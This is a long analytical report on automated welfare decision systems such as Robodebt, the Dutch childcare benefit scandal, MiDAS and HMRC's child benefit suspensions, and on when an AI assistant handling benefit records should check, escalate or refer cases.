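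When the model selected parents, the authority suspended their payments while it investigated. If a parent could not prove the hours of care or the family's own contribution, the authority demanded back the full year's benefit, even if the parent had acted in good faith. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, describes this as an "all or nothing approach" in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). Some families had to repay about €30,000 a year for several years. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, said in DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that it was out of all proportion to make someone repay €10,000 because they couldn't justify €10, and that the law had not obliged the tax office to do so.

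Some of this had causes other than the model. After news of a large benefit fraud in 2013, the tax authority set up a team to pursue people who organised such frauds. The team assumed that 80 percent of the benefit recipients it looked at were "bad" and 20 percent "good". In one investigation of a childminding agency, the authority unlawfully stopped payments to whole groups of parents.

The investigation of the childminding agency found no fraud, so the 80 percent estimate was wrong. Even if it had been right, stopping payments to 100 families would have cut off 20 innocent ones. By the exam-marking rule, that is acceptable only if harming an innocent family is at most four times as bad as stopping a guilty one is good (λ ≤ 4). That ratio is hard to accept when the innocent family may lose its childcare, and then a job or a home.

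Between 2012 and 2019, the authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with malice or gross negligence. According to the Dutch parliamentary inquiry, whose findings the Venice Commission relied on, the label was unjustified in 94 percent of cases. A case counted as unjustified if officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parent the grounds, so the figure does not show that 94 percent of the parents had made no mistake. Some cases may have counted only because officials had not properly recorded a reason, but they should never have applied so serious a label without recording one.

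Reviewing the rule should have fixed the problem here too. Parents challenged the all-or-nothing reading in court, and some won at first instance. The tax authority appealed, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the authority's reading until 23 October 2019. Reviewing a shared rule once is enough only if the reviewer gets it right, and for years the Council's mistake affected everyone subject to the rule.

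Parliament passed a hardship law in 2020, and the old repayment clause applied only until 1 January 2021. The government resigned two weeks later. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), and DutchNews (2022) reported a further €3.7 million fine for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which included some of the same parents. The tax authority told the regulator that it had deleted the data on dual nationality by mid-2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Data-driven fraud profiling remains in dispute, and in May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' page on *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

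### Michigan's fraud findings

In 2010, after the recession, Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024). In October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which took over work from human adjudicators. State officials said the system was saving money and rooting out fraud (Michigan Public, 2015).

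MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if no answer came in time, it could record a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, so a $1,000 discrepancy could become a demand for $5,000. Fraud requires intent. Mismatched records can show that somebody made a mistake, but neither they nor an unanswered questionnaire can show that the claimant meant to deceive. MiDAS therefore made a more serious accusation than Robodebt did, based on much the same kind of evidence.

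Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had wrongly flagged 93 percent of those it reviewed.

Government Technology reported that the agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, when MiDAS ran without human backup. The agency was then reviewing about 28,000 other findings in which staff had played some part, and those had a lower but still significant error rate. Applying the 93 percent to all 53,633 cases, which gives nearly 50,000 false accusations, would therefore overstate the total. The lower error rate suggests that staff caught some mistakes, but it may also reflect differences between the cases that reached staff and those that didn't.

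Michigan's state auditor found in 2016 that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the other 92 percent is not an error rate for all findings. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people it accused, so many could not appeal in time. Some of the worst errors may therefore never have been appealed.

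The agency ended fully automatic findings in August 2015. Claimants who had lost money brought a class action, which ended in a $20 million settlement. The University of Michigan puts their wait for it at nearly nine years.

### A bank deposit as income in South Africa

The Australian, Dutch and Michigan systems mostly took money back from people, while South Africa's automated checks for the Social Relief of Distress grant kept people from receiving it. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for people without an income or another grant. It pays R370 a month (about $23), almost 50 percent below the country's food poverty line. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, describes the system in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

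South African regulations in 2022 limited applications to an online form. Software then checked each applicant's bank account and government databases, and in many cases the agency treated the result as final. One test counted any bank deposit as income, even though it could be a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else. The aunt's $200 gift raised the same problem, but here the software did not check what the money was. It recorded either an income or no income, with no option for "unclear". Rejected applicants could appeal only online.

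About 16 million people received the grant at first. In 2022 only 5.6 million did, although the government itself put the target group at about 18.3 million. The gap of 12.7 million includes people who were wrongly refused, but also people who never managed to apply online and people who were never checked. Missing more than two-thirds of the target group is a large problem, whatever share of the gap the bank checks caused.

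Checking every doubtful deposit by hand would have been expensive for such a small grant. Suppose a check costs R400 and always finds the truth. If the agency counts only one month's R370 as the loss from a wrong refusal, it should never pay for a check. If the same mistake would recur for a year, the loss is R4,440, and the agency should check whenever it is less than 91 percent sure that a refusal is correct. The harm is also greater than the money lost, since applicants live below the food poverty line. The agency could resolve the doubt more cheaply by asking the applicant, in the same online form, where the deposit came from.

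In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set a hearing for 25 August 2026. The case is therefore less settled than Robodebt, where the government conceded the legal point.

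### New Zealand: when staff process the errors

Wrongful decisions can spread quickly without automation. In 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrongly suspended some people's benefits, and thousands of pensioners missed a winter energy payment, according to *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) by the Public Service Association, a trade union. The union says that a law change parliament had rushed through the year before swamped the ministry with paperwork, and that staff processed the cases after hundreds of their colleagues had lost their jobs.

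The union represents those staff and opposes the cuts, so it has a motive to blame the government rather than its members. The official account has also been unreliable. The prime minister and the responsible minister both said the law change had cut nobody's benefits, but the broadcaster RNZ later reported that they were wrong. RNZ's report supports the union's claim that suspensions happened, though not necessarily its view that job cuts caused them.

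If the union is right about the backlog, an assistant that sent more cases to staff would have lengthened the queue. A longer queue costs the state some overpayments if the ministry keeps paying claimants while they wait, but if it suspends their payments, every referral can do the same harm as a wrong decision, at least until someone opens the file. An office that wants its assistant to escalate serious cases therefore has to decide first whether payments continue during the wait.

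### How much could caution have prevented?

More caution would have helped in all four systems, but by different amounts. Each system also depended on choices that belonged to ministers, managers or courts, which an assistant could only have flagged.

| System | What more caution could have prevented | What an assistant could only have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Debts for people who had claimed for only part of the year | Averaging without a change in the law |
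| Dutch childcare benefit | Suspensions on a score without reasons | Repayment of a whole year's benefit over a small gap in proof |
| MiDAS | Fraud findings without evidence of intent | The decision to remove adjudicators |
| South African grant | Refusals over unexplained deposits | Online-only applications and appeals |

Michigan's failure comes closest to being purely a lack of caution. A system that applied a higher standard to accusations of fraud than to simple overpayments would have sent nearly all its cases to an adjudicator or dropped the accusation. In South Africa, asking one question about each deposit would have prevented some wrongful refusals, but it wouldn't have helped people who couldn't get online.

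In the Dutch case, a better-calibrated model would have flagged different parents for investigation, and perhaps fewer innocent ones. But it would not have reduced how much each flagged parent lost, because under the rules a missing receipt still led to a debt of thousands of euros.

Robodebt is the hardest to classify. A cautious system would have refused to raise most of the debts, so in that sense caution would have worked. But averaging was deliberate, and the forecast savings depended on it. The officials who removed mention of it from the Cabinet proposal would probably not have bought an assistant that put it back. If they had used one to draft the proposal, it could have warned them that the text left out the calculation and the legal advice, but they could have deleted the warning.

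A warning does more good if it also reaches somebody who has no interest in ignoring it. Australia's Ombudsman lacked the full record in 2017. An agency could keep an assistant's warnings in a log that auditors, tribunals and the Ombudsman can read and that the responsible officials can't edit. The log would fill with trivial doubts if the assistant flagged everything, so over-caution would be a problem here too. Even a clear log might not have helped in the Netherlands, where the highest administrative court knew about the rule and upheld it.

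Some of the agencies' aims were legitimate. Some claimants do owe money, and the Dutch fraud of 2013 was real. A government that never acted without certainty would lose some of the money it needs to pay benefits. But an agency that finds a discrepancy can also drop the matter, instead of demanding the money at once or paying somebody to investigate. For many five-year-old discrepancies, that would have been both more cautious and cheaper. Suppose an old discrepancy has a 30 percent chance of reflecting a debt, the debt would average A$1,000, and a proper check costs A$400. The expected recovery is A$300, less than the cost of the check, so it makes sense to drop the matter. The royal commission noted that nobody knows how many of the debts Robodebt recovered were smaller than the cost of recovering them.

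### What carries over to language models

An AI assistant can avoid some of the faults of fixed rules. Robodebt's software could divide a claimant's yearly income by 26 but could not read a letter saying she had left her job in December. A language model could read the letter, compare it with the dates of her claim and tell the caseworker that averaging didn't fit. It could also ask about a deposit or explain why a result might be wrong. These abilities help only if the agency lets the assistant's warnings affect its decisions. Robodebt's officials already had enough evidence to know that averaging gave wrong amounts.

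A language model could also make some of the old faults worse. Robodebt's debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the sum, which made them hard to challenge but also made people suspicious. An assistant could write a clear, courteous letter justifying a debt that didn't exist, and some people might pay because the letter sounded right.

Errors by a language model may also be harder to challenge in court. Anyone with a calculator could show the flaw in averaging, and one ruling on the method settled hundreds of thousands of cases. An assistant might count one claimant's deposit as income and another's as a loan because they described the money in different words. A judge would then have no single rule to strike down, and each claimant might have to prove the mistake separately. An agency can reduce this risk by having the assistant apply a written rule and record which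 rule it used.

Amnesty International wants governments to avoid opaque systems in high-risk areas such as detecting benefit fraud, and to ban the use of algorithms that keep learning while in use for decisions with legal effect. The ban would not cover a language model with fixed weights, which does not learn from each case it handles, but the objection to opacity would still apply. The Dutch official had a number without reasons. An assistant gives a caseworker reasons in fluent prose, but they may not be what produced the answer, so she is better off than the Dutch official only if she can check them against the rule and the file.

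Of these problems, the treatment of people who didn't reply applies most directly to AI assistants, because it doesn't depend on the kind of software. An agency could put the most careful assistant available in charge of its letters and have it report every doubt accurately, but if the agency still cut off anyone who failed to reply within two weeks, the assistant's caution would protect only the people who answered.

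## Is routine record-keeping really low stakes?

Recording an address is routine, and this report has so far used it as the example of a task that an assistant can do alone. That is usually right, but an error in a routine record can do harm once somebody acts on it. If an agency cuts off people who don't answer its letters, a wrong address can harm a family far more than the clerk who typed it could have guessed.

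### From a wrong address to a stopped benefit

Suppose a clerk types 41 Mill Street instead of 14 for a mother who claims UK Child Benefit. At first nothing goes wrong, because the money still reaches her bank account. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The mistake can therefore stay in her file for years.

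Then HMRC opens an enquiry into whether she still lives in the country. Under the procedure it used in autumn 2025, the rest would go like this:

1. HMRC suspends her payments and posts a letter to 41 Mill Street, asking for proof of residence within a month.
2. The mother notices that £44.95 a week has stopped arriving, but doesn't know why.
3. The month passes without a reply, and HMRC ends her claim.
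4. HMRC posts its decision to the same wrong address, so she doesn't learn that she can ask for a review.

If she sorts it out by phone after 13 weeks, she will have gone without £584 in the meantime. Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments, but this helps her only if the letter arrives.

The stakes of the typing error depend on the date. Suppose one family in 50 gets such a letter in any year, and a wrong address then always costs the family £584. The expected harm over the next year is about £12 on the day the clerk makes the error and £584 on the day HMRC posts the letter. If a £5 check always finds the right address, an assistant should skip the check on the first day if it is more than 57 percent sure of the address, but on the second day only if it is more than 99 percent sure.

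### Airline bookings and child benefit

HMRC has run such enquiries. Between August and October 2025, it suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants because Home Office travel data suggested they had left the UK. By 27 July 2026, it had found that about 14,400 of them were eligible and about 9,300 were not, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to Parliament's Treasury Committee. Roughly three in five of the suspensions therefore affected families who should have been paid.

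Most of the travel data came from details that airlines collect before a flight, so it included people who cancelled or missed their flight. An unused booking matters little to an airline, but HMRC treated it as a sign of emigration. The data also covered only flights, so people seemed never to have returned if they flew out and came home by ferry, or flew from Northern Ireland and came back across the land border. Of 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, 744 turned out to be eligible. Even a return flight could be missing from HMRC's records. The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* described a father who flew in and out of Heathrow for a five-day holiday in Vienna, and later got a letter saying that HMRC had no record of his return.

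HMRC knew the data had gaps, and the Home Office had advised against relying on the data alone. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12 percent of the matches. Those staff weren't available in time for the full rollout. HMRC thought the check was too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after suspending payments. In October it trained the new staff to do a simpler version, which let it reinstate 5,327 payments by mid-November, 22 percent of all those it had suspended.

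Before the rollout, HMRC had judged that eligible claimants would face only a "small additional administrational burden". It then sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, in place of a six-page one. The travel search also grew from the last 12 months to the last five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. An internal audit found that HMRC had not formally assessed the risks of its decisions.

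The pilot had seemed to justify immediate suspension, because 61 percent of the claimants investigated were ineligible. Under the exam-marking rule, suspending everyone at that rate makes sense if stopping an eligible family's money does at most 1.6 times as much harm as stopping an ineligible claim does good. In the rollout, where 39 percent were ineligible, the limit falls to about 0.6. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because HMRC let people in the rollout confirm their eligibility by phone, and some ineligible people may have passed as eligible that way. But removing the payroll check would have lowered the rate in any case.

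The exercise did find a lot of genuine overpayment, and HMRC puts the savings at £60 million. HMRC also told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided on each suspension. An AI assistant could have made the problem worse or better depending on how it summarised the travel data. If it shortened "booked a flight for 3 May, no record of boarding" to "left the UK on 3 May", an official reading the summary couldn't tell that the departure was in doubt.

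### The wrong reason for refusing food

When staff at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development refuse an emergency grant for food, they choose a reason from a list of codes. 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026) found that over six years they had refused more than 8,000 applications with the recorded reason that food was not an essential need. The ministry called this an administrative error. It said that staff had picked a category meant for other payments, that this didn't make the underlying decisions wrong, and that it had happened in 0.094 percent of more than 8.5 million applications.

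That percentage makes the error look rarer than it was, because most of the 8.5 million applications were approved and needed no refusal code. The ministry says it approves 94 to 96 percent of food grant applications each year. If that held for all six years, staff refused between 340,000 and 510,000 applications and used the wrong code for about one in 50 of them.

A wrong code does harm even if the ministry is right that most of the refusals were correct. Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* (2021) reported that a woman asked for a $20 food grant after spending all her money on a vet's bill. On the phone, the ministry refused because she had spent her last two grants on vet bills, but the letter that followed said food wasn't essential. If she had relied on the letter to challenge the decision, she would have argued that people need to eat and not addressed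 the real reason for the refusal. Wrong codes also distort the ministry's figures on why it turns people away. Waatea News' *FOOD IS A HUMAN RIGHT* (2026) reported that the Child Poverty Action Group, a campaigning charity, doesn't accept that the problem is merely clerical and sees deeper faults in the welfare system.

The Spinoff's *Ministry apologises after beneficiary told food 'not an essential need'* (2026) reports that the ministry had known about the mistake since at least 2021 and was still apologising for new cases in January 2026. If the code never applies to food, the software can prevent the mistake without AI by leaving the code off the list for food grants, so staff don't have to read a warning.

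### Care notes written by AI

Case notes are harder to protect from error than codes, because no list of permitted entries can show whether a sentence is true. Agencies are also using AI for more of them. In 2025, 85 UK local authorities used the same transcription tool. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (November 2026) announced guidance to help more social care services use AI.

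Caseworkers rely on case notes when making later decisions. In interviews for *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), practitioners said that a useful note records whether the client accepted or declined what was offered, any obstacles (such as a missing document or an eligibility problem), and the next step. If an assistant writes that a man "declined" help when he had asked for time to think, the next caseworker may not offer it again.

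In *Scribe and prejudice*, Imogen Parker (2026) described what social workers and officials in 17 local authorities told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, about AI transcription tools. The social workers in this small sample were overwhelmingly enthusiastic, and many said the tools freed up time. They had also caught serious errors, including false reports that someone had thought of suicide. Some spent a few minutes checking a transcript and others spent hours, so nobody knows how many such errors got through. Careful checking may also use up the time saved.

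*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (2026), co-written by Koeszegi, reports an experiment in Austrian nursing homes that tested a prototype on 40 recordings of real conversations between care workers and residents. Every summary contained something useful, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant material. Because this finding groups irrelevant material with inaccurate material, it doesn't show how many summaries could have misled anyone.

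Omissions may be a bigger danger than inventions. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made male and female versions of each that were identical except for gender, and had several models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma used about 5 percent more words about physical health for men, a small gap on average, but some pairs differed badly. In one, the man's summary mentioned "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck", while the woman's mentioned only her current situation and healthcare needs. Rickman found only 18 made-up medical terms across all the models, in about 1.6 million chances to make one up, so the differences came mostly from what Gemma left out.

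Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But a social worker may not notice that a broken neck is missing, and councils that give more care to people with greater needs could end up giving women less. A second AI model may not notice what is missing either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models checking AI-written clinical notes tend to overlook omissions. One of its prompts tells the checker to consider each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript, which steers it towards what the note contains.

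### What tells an assistant that a record matters?

The stakes of an administrative task depend on how other people will later use the result and whether they will have other information to rely on. Names such as typing, filing or summarising describe only what the worker is doing, yet agencies and suppliers often sort tasks by name. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that companies design and market the tools for administrative tasks such as note-taking. The label can also have legal consequences, since the EU's AI Act exempts some preparatory tasks from its rules for high-risk systems.

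If the name of a record or task doesn't show its stakes, an assistant can learn them in other ways. An agency can label its records and tasks, such as "mailing address", as low, medium or high stakes. The organisation that deploys the assistant can give it written instructions. Or the assistant can infer the stakes from the conversation and the file.

If the agency sets the label, auditors can read it and every claimant gets the same treatment. But the label applies to a type of record, not to the particular case, so the address label would be the same on the day of the slip and the day of the letter. Labels also go out of date when a process changes, as HMRC's "small" burden did when the form grew to 14 pages. The agency also has a reason to set labels low, for the same reason it prefers a low cost of error.

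Written instructions can be more exact. An office could tell its assistant to confirm any change of address with the claimant if a letter with a deadline is due to go out within 30 days. That works only if the assistant has access to the schedule of letters, and a supplier that writes one set of instructions for 40 agencies may not know their schedules. Instructions can also fail because the model applies them differently than the professionals who wrote them intended.

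*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* shows how this happens. The researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whether case notes showed progress towards each goal in a family's service plan. They compared its answers with a researcher's on 6,031 notes from 100 cases. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.60 for cases that lasted under five months and 0.40 for those that lasted roughly eight months to a year. In that longer group, the model wrongly marked 47 percent of the irrelevant notes as relevant. It matched goals that mentioned a "safety plan" to notes about safety in general. It also missed a note about a mother being in a psychiatric hospital, because the note gave only the hospital's initials and the number of a legal form.

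A larger model would probably have recognised the form. But the service plans also became outdated. In one example, the goal was for a parent to have positive contact with a family member, but the parent was put under house arrest and couldn't visit. Notes about the arrest were unrelated to the written goal but mattered more to the family. An assistant told to treat notes about the plan as important and the rest as background would have wrongly treated the arrest notes as background, even if it had classified every note correctly.

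A model that infers the stakes can detect risks no one planned for, such as when a claimant mentions that her eviction hearing is tomorrow. But the request "change 41 to 14 Mill Street" contains nothing about harm. The danger comes from a letter in HMRC's outgoing post, and a model that can't see the post can't infer it. Wording can also easily skew the inference, since a caseworker who learns that "urgent" gets more careful treatment may start writing it everywhere.

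### Can a model detect high stakes?

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested whether the stakes of a text can be predicted from a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes the text. They used probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input. They trained the probes on one of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, using artificial examples that another model, GPT-4o, had written and labelled as high or low stakes. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, which included medical notes, requests to chatbots and posts about mental health.

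The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, meaning that they scored a randomly chosen high-stakes text above a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91 percent of the time on average. They matched medium-sized language models that classified the text itself, while using about a millionth of the compute. The activations therefore contain information about stakes, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to answer more carefully.

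In an office, the number of false alarms matters more than the average. When set to flag only 1 percent of low-stakes texts by mistake, the probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 percent. Half of the test examples were high-stakes, but the share would be much smaller in a records office. If 100 of 10,000 record changes were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them, miss 57 and raise 99 false alarms, so about 70 percent of its flags would be wrong.

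The real figures could well be worse. GPT-4o supplied the labels, although people who checked samples mostly agreed with it. The researchers also removed texts whose stakes were ambiguous, a group that would include many benefit records, and none of the datasets concerned welfare. Single words could also mislead the probe. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered its score for serious cases. However, adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and a benefits agency could label that many in an afternoon.

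McKenzie and colleagues recommend using the probe as a low-compute first filter and sending the cases it classifies with the least confidence to a stronger model. One stronger model did as well when it read only 40 percent of the cases as when it read them all. A false alarm at this first stage uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt anybody.

### Where the checks should go

Even if any record can end up stopping a benefit, an assistant that treated every record as critical would give staff too many warnings. An office that makes 50,000 record changes a year would spend more than 800 hours on warnings if each took one minute. After the first few hundred false alarms, clerks would probably click through without reading. They would then miss the warnings that mattered, such as one about a letter due tomorrow, and make the errors the warnings were meant to prevent.

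A better approach is to check a record when it first triggers a consequence. New Zealand's ministry refused about 88,000 of more than 1.4 million applications for food grants in 2025, so checking the reason code at the point of refusal would have affected about 6 percent of applications. HMRC pays Child Benefit to 6.9 million families and suspended it for about one in 290 of them in the first rollout. Confirming an address by phone or text message before each suspension would have been far cheaper than verifying every address on file, and might also have revealed that the claimant was at home in the UK.

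Such a check has to use different evidence. An official who looks up the address again in the same file will find 41 Mill Street and proceed. HMRC's payroll check worked because employers' records don't depend on airline bookings. The check also has to work when staff are short, which HMRC's didn't. The software could refuse to suspend a payment until somebody has entered the result of the check, so the family would keep its money until someone was free to do it.

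Checking a record only when a decision depends on it works less well for care notes, because a need missing from the notes may never prompt a decision. If a summary leaves out a woman's fall, nobody thinks of offering her extra care, so nobody checks the file. Some facts are also much easier to check on the day. A social worker can correct a false report of suicidal thoughts that afternoon, but six months later she may not remember the conversation. An assistant that writes care notes should therefore ask about the few points that later decisions are likely to depend on, while the worker still knows the answer. For example, it could ask, "The note says he refused care. Did he refuse all of it, or only the morning visit?"

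## Should an assistant be more careful about refusing a benefit than about granting one?

An office that checks its records only when they are about to cause harm will mostly check refusals and suspensions, because payments rarely seem harmful. In effect, it treats wrongly refusing a benefit as worse than wrongly granting one. That is usually right, but the difference can be smaller than it looks, because agencies often treat a wrongly granted benefit as a debt the recipient must repay.

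### Two thresholds

A family that wrongly loses its food benefit may run short of food within days. If the agency wrongly grants the benefit instead, the family is better off for the time being, and the agency can end the payments at its next review. A wrongful refusal is also easier to miss, because the agency will review a household it pays but may never hear again from one it turned away. Social Security News (2026), a US blog, quoted an inspector general's finding that the Social Security Administration had denied retirement benefits to 1,347 people who were entitled to more than $3 million, or at least $2,200 each.

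Some people never appeal because they don't know they can, or don't know what the agency decided. When states refused, ended or suspended SNAP benefits in the 2023 fiscal year, they sent an inaccurate notice in 18 percent of cases and no notice in 7 percent, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

The threshold formula can treat the two errors separately. Let q be the probability that a claimant qualifies, G the cost of a wrongful grant, R the cost of a wrongful refusal and r the cost of a referral. If the reviewer is always right, the assistant should grant the benefit alone when

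(1 − q)G < r,

refuse it alone when

qR < r,

and refer the case otherwise. Suppose again that a referral costs $30 and a wrongful refusal $3,000, and that a wrongful grant costs $600 before somebody corrects it. The assistant then has to be 95 percent sure to grant the benefit and 99 percent sure to refuse it. If it is 97 percent sure of its answer, it should act alone when the answer is yes and ask an official when the answer is no.

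### When a grant becomes a debt

The $600 is correct only if the claimant loses nothing when the agency finds its mistake. But a state can reclaim a SNAP overpayment it discovers, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia had third highest SNAP payment error rate in country in 2024* (2025) noted, and by then the family has spent the money on food. In the UK, a review in November 2025 found 86,900 carers with overpayment debts caused by systemic problems at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), not their own errors, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

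If repayment causes $900 of hardship on top of the original $600, the assistant needs to be 98 percent sure before it grants a benefit. If it causes $2,400 of hardship, the asymmetry disappears. Rachidi (2026) argues in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* that the debate about SNAP errors has overlooked the people improper payments affect most, low-income households. The size of the asymmetry is partly a policy choice, because an agency that wrote off the overpayments it had caused would make wrongful grants much less harmful to claimants, though not to taxpayers.

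Taxpayers lose large sums to overpaid benefits. The DWP overpaid £9.9 billion in the year ending in 2026, or 3.2 percent of the total, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* gave slightly older figures for both kinds of error: £9.5 billion overpaid and £4 billion underpaid. For the two totals to do equal harm, each pound underpaid would have to do about 2.4 times as much harm as a pound overpaid. This is easier to believe for a family behind on its rent than for one with savings.

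### Letting software approve but not refuse

As R rises, the confidence needed for a refusal approaches 100 percent, and it becomes simpler to let software approve claims but never refuse them. Canada's immigration department sorts visitor visa applications roughly this way. Software can find routine applicants eligible, while officers handle the rest and make every refusal. The main argument for such a rule is accountability, since an official can hear the applicant's side and answer for the decision.

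The DWP does something similar with advances on Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first regular payment, and repay it later. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that after the department opened online applications, it received 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. People will exploit a system that approves too easily, which is a reason not to set the threshold for grants too low.

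In 2021 the department introduced a machine learning model that scores each request before payment and refers the riskiest to an official, who approves or declines them. Over three years, officials declined about 7,000 of these requests, which saved less than £5 million, or at most around £700 per refusal. By 2024–25 annual fraud in advances had fallen to between zero and £60 million, but the department attributes most of the improvement to other controls. It paid 1.4 million advances that year. The number of refusals doesn't show how many flagged people had a valid claim and waited unnecessarily. When Trendall's colleagues asked what the model had cost, the department didn't say.

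The department's own fairness analysis found that the model was more likely to flag people who weren't UK nationals, but officials declined the same share of flagged requests in both groups. Suppose 10,000 UK nationals and 10,000 others ask for an advance, the model flags 1 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second, and officials decline half of the flagged requests. The flags look equally accurate for both groups, but 50 UK nationals and 100 others with good claims have had to wait for a review. A real difference in fraud rates could produce this pattern. A citizens' rights watchdog looked into possible nationality discrimination and closed the matter without further action, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

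The results for age are harder to defend. The model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, even though those flags were less likely to be correct. The department concluded that the model wasn't working as well as expected and plans to retrain it.

Even these accuracy figures are reliable only if officials judge each request on its merits. If an official reads a flag as a sign of guilt, she will decline more of the flagged requests, and each refusal will count as evidence that the model was right. The department could test for this by mixing in some unflagged requests without telling officials which ones they are.

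### Selection for review

A person whom a model flags may keep her benefit but still have the burden of a review. In November 2026, International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* reported that the DWP was testing an AI model that identifies Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews check whether claimants get the right amount, and the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a selected claim may involve an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, and they do decide how each review ends, but the model helps determine who has to go through one.

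The department has estimated that about 30 percent of the claims it reviews are incorrect, according to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. So for every three incorrect claims it finds, seven people with correct claims go through a review. If a model raised the share to 50 percent, that number would fall to three. This is a good argument for using AI to select claims, provided the department uses the improvement to review fewer people and not just to find more errors with the same number of reviews.

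Peter Schofield, the department's permanent secretary, told MPs that the reviews were initially expected to return £7 for every £1. That ratio leaves out the harm reviews do to claimants. Suppose a review takes £100 of staff time and saves £700 on average. The £600 gain would vanish if each person with a correct claim suffered about £860 of harm. Most reviews probably do much less harm than that, but a few do far more.

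Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of Jane, a 64-year-old in Bristol. The DWP had known since 2018 that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. She tried to take her own life during a review that began in August 2024 and led to a demand for nearly £2,000. A watchdog later found that the DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges. The DWP opened another review within three months, although it is supposed to wait at least six, and yet another in November 2026. When she complained, she says, a helpline worker told her, "You are getting free money, what are you moaning about?" The DWP has since apologised and told her it won't review her again.

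One case can't show how common such harm is. But software could easily enforce the six-month gap and require an official's approval before selecting anyone whose file records a suicide risk. After feedback from claimants and elected representatives, the department has already stopped routinely pausing flagged Universal Credit claims while officials investigate, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. That change made a wrong flag less harmful without changing the model's accuracy.

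Outsiders can't easily judge how often the flags are wrong. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what proportion were upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department gave none of those figures in its answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), and said it doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This is compatible with the test, since a Targeted Case Review isn't a fraud investigation, but the distinction may matter little to someone who has to prove that her claim is correct.

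### What a state pays for each error

A new funding rule in the United States gives states a reason to weigh wrongly granting a benefit very differently from wrongly refusing one. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6 percent will pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of that cost, depending on the rate. A state that hands out $1 billion in benefits a year would save at least $50 million by getting its error rate just below 6 percent.

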